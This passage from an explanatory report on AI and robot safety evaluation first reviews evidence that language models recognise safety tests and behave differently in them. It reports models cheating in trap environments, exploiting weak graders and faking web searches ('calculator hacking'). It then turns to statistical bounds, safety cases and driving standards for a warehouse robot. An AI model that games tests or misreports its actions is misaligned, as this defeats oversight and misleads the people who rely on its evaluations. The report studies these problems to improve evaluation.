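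Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by examining the model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means an internal sense of being tested appears connected to a concrete choice the model made. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from the system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. For that model, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

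As cheema points out, the 43% doesn't measure which way the choices changed or by how much. If recognition had made the model safe in all of those transcripts and had no effect in the others, the true failure rate would be about 1.75 times the observed one. If it had made the model behave worse, the audit would overstate the danger.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports a similar trend in Chinese models, which went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The figures come from Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore. It gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

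### Whether their behaviour changes

To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, a tester can change what the model believes while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with an environment built to tempt models into cheating. The only change was an added opening line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For its successor, Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%.

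In the formula, r was about 0.93 for the first model and 0.21 for the second. The second figure may be too high, because Fable 5.2 could have recognised some tests without the line, which would have lowered the 34%. Across a larger set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and the next most honest model, Opus 5.5, in about 30%. Yet Fable 5.2 cheated on a flawed coding task that nobody had built as a trap, and peralice's impression was that the two models exploit weak graders about equally often. We would expect this pattern if Fable 5.2 recognises the traps. But the work took only a couple of days, peralice calls it very tentative, and the comparison with and without the line used a single environment.

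OpenAI found the opposite effect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar decisions from real use. The agents were working through long tasks when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six handled these situations worse in the tests than in real use.

The likely reason is that the models misjudged what the tests measured. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true objective substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a false objective lowered that rate. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

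The finding that a bare announcement changes nothing is weaker than it sounds, because the agents were being tested both with and without the announcement. If they had already recognised the tests, they learned nothing new from it.

### Is recognition mostly harmless?

In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested much more than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. OpenAI's work on o3 gives some support to the view that the effects are modest. During one stage of training, voiced suspicion in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. In a test of power-seeking, the model reasoned increasingly about oversight, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it began.

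Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, cites the same rise to 20.6% as evidence that recognition is undermining safety tests. Other results from o3 favour this view, since Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report that the model's remarks about being tested causally affected how often it misbehaved. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites two studies that link such spontaneous remarks to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in which altering a model's internal sense of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

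Anthropic ran an experiment of that kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, suppressing the internal signals reduced the rate at which the model voiced suspicion of a test from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Interfering with a network can affect more than its ability to recognise a test, so some of that rise may have another cause.

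Whether such an effect is modest depends on the claim. A few percentage points may not matter much to someone comparing the average behaviour of two models, but the warehouse developer claims fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, so a rise from 0% to even 1% would put the true rate at ten times the limit. The contrast between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 shows that a reassuring result for one model may not hold for the next, so the developer has to measure r again after every update.

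### More realistic scenarios

The simplest remedy is to remove the traces. The warehouse developer can copy the clutter of real inboxes, vary the names and order numbers, and place the dangerous request among forty routine ones. The developer can then check whether this worked by mixing generated scenarios with real records and asking a capable model to pick out the real ones.

Williams and colleagues used a version of this check on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would have been dangerous, so a second language model simulated the results of its commands. A judge then had to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time.

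The researchers then gave the simulating model more to work from: the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. With all four, the judge chose the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing, but the judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might still see a difference.

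Ivanov reports making LURE, a set of scheming tests that models could not distinguish from real use. If this holds for newer models, it matters more than realism in ordinary tasks, because scheming tests need an unusual temptation, which makes them hard to disguise.

The developer should rewrite scenarios that the agent recognises as tests, rather than delete them, and report how many remain recognisable. Deleting them can remove the cases the test is meant to cover, as an overly strict realism filter does. In the earlier example of 1,000 tests, where the agent recognised all 100 tempting ones, deletion would leave 200 scenarios with no temptation in them.

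### Tests built from real conversations

Another approach starts from real situations. For their deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues took random ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, used the results to forecast how often each would occur after release, and later checked the forecasts against real traffic.

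As the table above shows, GPT-5.2 labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones. Most of the simulation's forecasts of how often forbidden content would appear were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

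The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. A model can therefore behave differently in a simulation even when it rates the simulation as realistic as real use.

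Outside researchers can do something similar with public data. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

The warehouse developer could replay records from an earlier robot up to a decision and let the new planning model choose the next step. This tests only one step at a time, and only in situations the earlier robot met. It also finds few rare dangers. A failure that occurs once in a million decisions has about a 74% chance of not appearing in 300,000 replayed decisions. Developers therefore still need to construct scenarios for the rarest and worst cases, and these are also the scenarios an agent is most likely to recognise as tests.

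### Comparing tests with deployment

The planning model might recognise any scenario as a test, so the developer should also directly measure how its behaviour differs between tests and real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. This requires an event common enough to count in both settings. Contacts with people are too rare, but the model may receive a blocked-aisle warning every day. If it obeys 196 of 200 such warnings in tests and only 180 of 200 in real use, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the test results for rarer events deserve less trust.

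The real and generated warnings have to be alike in other respects. If the real ones come late in busy shifts and the generated ones come early in quiet shifts, workload could explain the difference just as well as recognition could. The developer can test this by generating warnings late in busy shifts. If the model obeys those as reliably as the early ones, workload is probably not the cause.

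## Writing the claim that the evidence supports

The warehouse developer began with 3,000 clean runs and claimed a contact rate below 1 in 1,000. A claim about a real warehouse also depends on W and u in the earlier bound, D ≤ W × G + u. W is the largest ratio between real and generated frequencies, and u is the share of real deliveries that the generator cannot produce. The robot and the warehouse figures are invented.

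### The full calculation

Suppose the developer has added the child, the cable and the other missing situations to the generator, and has made its rarest combinations more common. The finished robot then completes 3,000 new random runs without contact, so G is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. The developer also records 150 new deliveries, spread over different shifts and weeks, while people are still pushing the bins. The generator can reproduce all 150, so by the same zero-failure formula u is below about 0.02. Nobody has measured W, and the developer assumes that it is 5. The bound is then

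D ≤ 5 × 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.025

Each of the two measured limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. Raising that joint confidence to 95% would increase the bound to about 0.030.

The evidence therefore supports a contact rate below 2.5%, a bound 25 times the headline figure of 0.1%. In a warehouse with 1,000 deliveries a day, this bound allows up to 25 contacts a day instead of one. The robot may well do far better, since four-fifths of the bound comes from assuming that it hits someone in every delivery the generator can't produce.

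W is the weakest part of the calculation because it is an assumption, and the 90% confidence doesn't cover it. If W were 50, as it was earlier for a wet floor with a partly covered lens, the bound would be 0.07.

### Which further work lowers the bound

The table shows what the developer would gain from more work if every new run were free of contact and the generator could reproduce every new delivery.

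| Evidence | W × G | u | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 generated runs, 150 real deliveries | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| 30,000 generated runs, 150 real deliveries | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.0205 |
| 3,000 generated runs, 1,500 real deliveries | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 30,000 generated runs, 1,500 real deliveries | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.0025 |

Ten times as many generated runs lower the bound by 18%, while ten times as many real deliveries lower it by 72%. Real deliveries cost more, but at the starting point, one more lowers the bound by about as much as 80 more generated runs, so the developer should record more deliveries unless each one costs over 80 times as much as a run. Once there are 1,500 real deliveries, another one lowers the bound slightly less than another generated run does.

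Some of the new deliveries may also lie outside the generator's support. If 1% of real deliveries do, about 15 of the 1,500 will, and the limit on u will fall only to about 0.015. The bound would then be 0.020, hardly better than with more simulation, but the developer would have recordings of those 15 situations to add to the generator.

With W still at 5, the developer could support the original figure of 0.001 for the real warehouse with 30,000 generated runs and 6,000 real deliveries, all clean.

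### Results that change the wording

Suppose the tests kill only 6 of 10 mutants, and one survivor is a robot that doesn't recognise people on ladders. It survives because the generator never puts anyone on a ladder. The bound stays at 0.025, because u includes deliveries where someone is on a ladder, and the calculation already assumes a contact in each of those. The claim's wording still has to change, because a reader would otherwise assume that the tests included ladders.

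If the mutant hit people and the oracle missed it, the oracle may also have missed contacts in the intact robot's 3,000 "clean" runs. The developer then has to withdraw the figure based on those runs until someone has repaired the oracle and checked them again.

Missing combinations are much like missing ladders. If all levels are equally likely, the 3,000 runs miss about 5% of the five-way combinations. A robot that always failed in exactly one of the missing combinations would have a contact rate of 1 in 1,024 under the generator, just inside the limit of 0.001, so the limit already allows for a fault of that size. But the developer can't write that the robot has passed in every combination of five conditions.

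A version of the claim that the evidence supports might read: "With at least 90% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of deliveries at this site involve contact between a person and the robot or its load. This assumes that no situation is more than five times as common here as in the tests, and that the robot behaves as it did in simulation. The tests included every combination of three listed conditions but not every combination of five, and they did not include anyone on a ladder."

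If a language model plans the deliveries, it may recognise some of the tests. If it recognises a fraction *a* of them and always behaves safely in those, the first term rises to W × 0.001 / (1 − *a*) by the earlier formula. The second term stays the same because it is already a worst-case value.

| Share of tests recognised | First term | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
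| 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Making the scenarios realistic enough to cut the share the model recognises as tests from 98% to 80% would lower the upper bound on its failure rate in real use as much as running ten times as many tests. If the developer can't rule out that the model recognises every test, the clean runs put no limit on that rate.

### From "no failure found" to "safe in deployment"

The claims in this table run from weakest to strongest.

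| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can the warehouse developer make it? |
|---|---|---|
| No contact found in these 3,000 environments | Saved runs and an oracle that someone has checked | Yes |
| No contact found in any combination of three listed conditions | The above, plus a count of the combinations that occurred | Yes |
| Contact rate below 0.1% in environments from this generator | Independent random draws, new seeds, and a number of runs fixed in advance | Yes, with 95% confidence |
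| Contact rate below 2.5% in deliveries like those recorded | The above, plus a random sample of real deliveries, a limit on W, and evidence that the robot behaves the same in simulation and reality | Only by assuming W and matching behaviour |
| Contact rate below 0.1% in this warehouse | Much larger samples of both kinds, or about 3,000 contact-free deliveries by the real robot | No |
| Safe in deployment | A tolerated rate and evidence for every serious harm, and monitoring for as long as the robot is in use | No |

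Developers can easily slip from the third claim to the fifth by leaving out the words "from this generator". The last claim is different in kind because it covers harms other than contact, such as a robot blocking a fire exit. It also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, which tests can't settle.

### Arranging the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Many engineers draw it as a diagram in goal structuring notation, or GSN. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) lists its six elements, which the warehouse developer could fill in like this:

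| Element | What it contains | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | Fewer than 2.5% of deliveries involve contact |
| Strategy | The way a goal divides into smaller ones | Treat deliveries inside and outside the generator's support separately |
| Solution | The evidence for a goal | Records of the 3,000 runs and the 150 rebuilt deliveries |
| Context | The setting in which to read the claim | This site and this version of the software |
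| Assumption | Something the argument takes as true | W is at most 5 |
| Justification | The reason for accepting a step | Why 150 deliveries from these weeks represent later work |

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that a solution has to point to data or results. "The robot copes well in the dark" can't be a solution because it is another claim, which needs its own evidence. Laid out this way, the warehouse argument clearly lacks evidence for W, which appears only as an assumption. But a clear diagram can still rest on poor evidence, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) warns that GSN offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough.

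*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) gives a worked example for a simulated robot that visits numbered tiles around a circular room. The top goal, G1, is that the robot avoids collisions, and the underlying requirement is zero collisions during navigation. Three goals below it concern the navigation system, and six more concern how the engineers generate and evaluate test scenarios. The experiment supplies four of the eight items of evidence at the bottom: measurements from each scenario, a log of failures and collisions, a list of newly found dangerous layouts, and a report that links each kind of failure to the layout that triggers it.

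Hodge and colleagues made 512 layouts with each of three methods and ran every layout 50 times. Two methods placed tiles and obstacles at random. In the third, one language model wrote layouts, another criticised them, and the robot's results determined whether the next layouts should be similar or new. The language model's layouts caused more collisions and fewer successful runs, but they covered less of the range of possible layouts. Most used the maximum numbers of obstacles and tiles, and they tended to put obstacles in eight main directions from the centre. Hodge and colleagues recommend using random layouts for breadth and targeted ones to find failures.

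The robot did badly in some of the targeted layouts. In one, with a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, it had 144 collisions in 50 runs. That contradicts the top goal, so the safety case can't yet support a claim that the robot is safe. Engineers can use this result to improve the robot, either by retraining it on such layouts or by adding a monitor that stops it when it is stuck. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no absolute measure of coverage and that simulation differs from the real world. Their example therefore has a place for evidence about unknown situations, but no figure like u for how common those situations are.

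A safety case can also support a smaller decision than release. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a case for a coding agent that supports only funding further work, on the grounds that a full case could follow once the planned controls and evidence exist. It also records "defeaters", which are facts that could undo a claim. The warehouse developer could list the surviving ladder mutant as a defeater of any claim that the robot stops for everyone.

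### What standards ask of scenario coverage

Standards for automated driving deal with the same problem, though they don't apply to warehouse robots. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. As Hodge and colleagues describe it, developers must identify the conditions that trigger failures, verify the vehicle in known scenarios, and test for dangers they don't yet know about. A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, requires artificial edge cases for testing AI components but doesn't specify the method.

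The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles are more specific. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets a minimum list of traffic scenarios and requires manufacturers to generate others that cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations. Under the regulation, the values in critical scenarios shouldn't be limited to those already in databases, so a generator that only replays recorded speeds and distances would fall short.

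The regulation also suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the zero-failure formula, showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than 3,400 years of continuous driving. Manufacturers may use other measures if they show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

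A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Draft Regulation 185, which covers vehicle approvals, is not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

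Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the draft regulation, which requires manufacturers to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they use to judge whether their tests reasonably cover the vehicle's operating conditions and their boundaries. Assessors then check whether simulation, test-track and road results together cover enough to support the safety case. Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, adds that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. But none of the paragraphs it quotes contains that rule, and road results are part of the evidence that assessors combine.

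The quoted paragraphs let the manufacturer choose the measure and the target, so a high coverage figure could come from a short list of factors. Draft guidance may make this harder. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal to judge coverage by the operating environment, the vehicle's abilities, the type of scenario and the rules of the road together, because no single one is enough. Under a second proposal, manufacturers would justify the number of scenarios they chose, but according to GlobalAutoRegs it drops references to statistical methods for choosing sample sizes. If the final guidance keeps that wording, a manufacturer could meet it without calculating anything like the warehouse bound. The earliest adoption date is March 2027.

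### When the evidence is too weak

A developer who needs 0.1% and can support only 2.5% has three main options besides collecting more of the same evidence.

**Extending the generator** makes sense when the developer can name what is missing. If the new version includes people on ladders, the robot can fail around them in simulation, where nobody gets hurt, and the developer can fix the fault. The extension lowers the true value of u, but the calculated limit stays at 0.02 until the developer records more real deliveries. The 150 existing recordings still count because a mutant, not the recordings, prompted the change. The 3,000 runs came from the old generator, so the developer has to draw new ones.

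**Narrowing the permitted conditions** removes dangers that the developer can't yet handle and can make accidents less harmful. The EU recently took this approach with driverless vehicles. Since 2022, its simplified approval scheme had capped each type at 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets out the requirements for lifting that cap, starting with vehicles that park themselves. These vehicles may drive no faster than 30 kilometres an hour within a restricted area, and their tests include small objects behind curves and on ramps.

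But narrower conditions leave the developer with less evidence. Suppose the robot is allowed to work only at night in wide aisles, and 1,200 of the generated runs and 60 of the real deliveries meet those conditions. The limits become 0.0025 for G and 0.05 for u, and with W at 5 the bound rises to about 0.06, even though the robot is probably safer. To lower the bound, the developer would need new tests within the narrower conditions. Narrowing the conditions also works only if something keeps the robot within them.

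**Releasing in stages** gives direct evidence about real use, without needing W or u. If the real robot makes 91 randomly chosen deliveries without contact, the contact rate is below 2.5% with 90% confidence, which matches the result of the calculation above. About 3,000 such deliveries without contact would support the original 0.1% claim with 95% confidence. Real deliveries also show how people react to the robot.

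The drawback is that people bear the risk while the developer learns. If the robot's contact rate were 2.5%, those first 91 deliveries would include two or three contacts on average. In the first stage, the robot therefore needs to move slowly, carry a light load and have a supervisor who can stop it. The developer has to count each contact the supervisor prevents as a contact, or the results will understate how often the robot would make contact without a supervisor.

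Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that releasing a vehicle under such uncertainty can be tolerable if its expected safety is acceptable and feedback quickly reduces the uncertainty. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a formal version of this idea by Bishop and colleagues. Early stages of deployment expose few people to risk, and each period of safe operation supports a stronger prediction about the next.

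Evidence from one stage helps less once the conditions change. In a numerical example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle has completed 200 failure-free scenarios in new conditions. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises confidence only from 0.844 to about 0.899, where it levels off. Further scenarios in the new conditions raise confidence more. A warehouse developer who moves the robot from the night shift to the day shift should therefore start again with a small, supervised stage.

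A slow supervised release seems the best choice for this robot, provided that contact at the permitted speed and load can't seriously injure anyone. New recordings from the release would go back into the generator. If contact could cause serious injury, the developer should keep testing in simulation and with dummies. Either way, the developer should decide before the first delivery what will stop the release.
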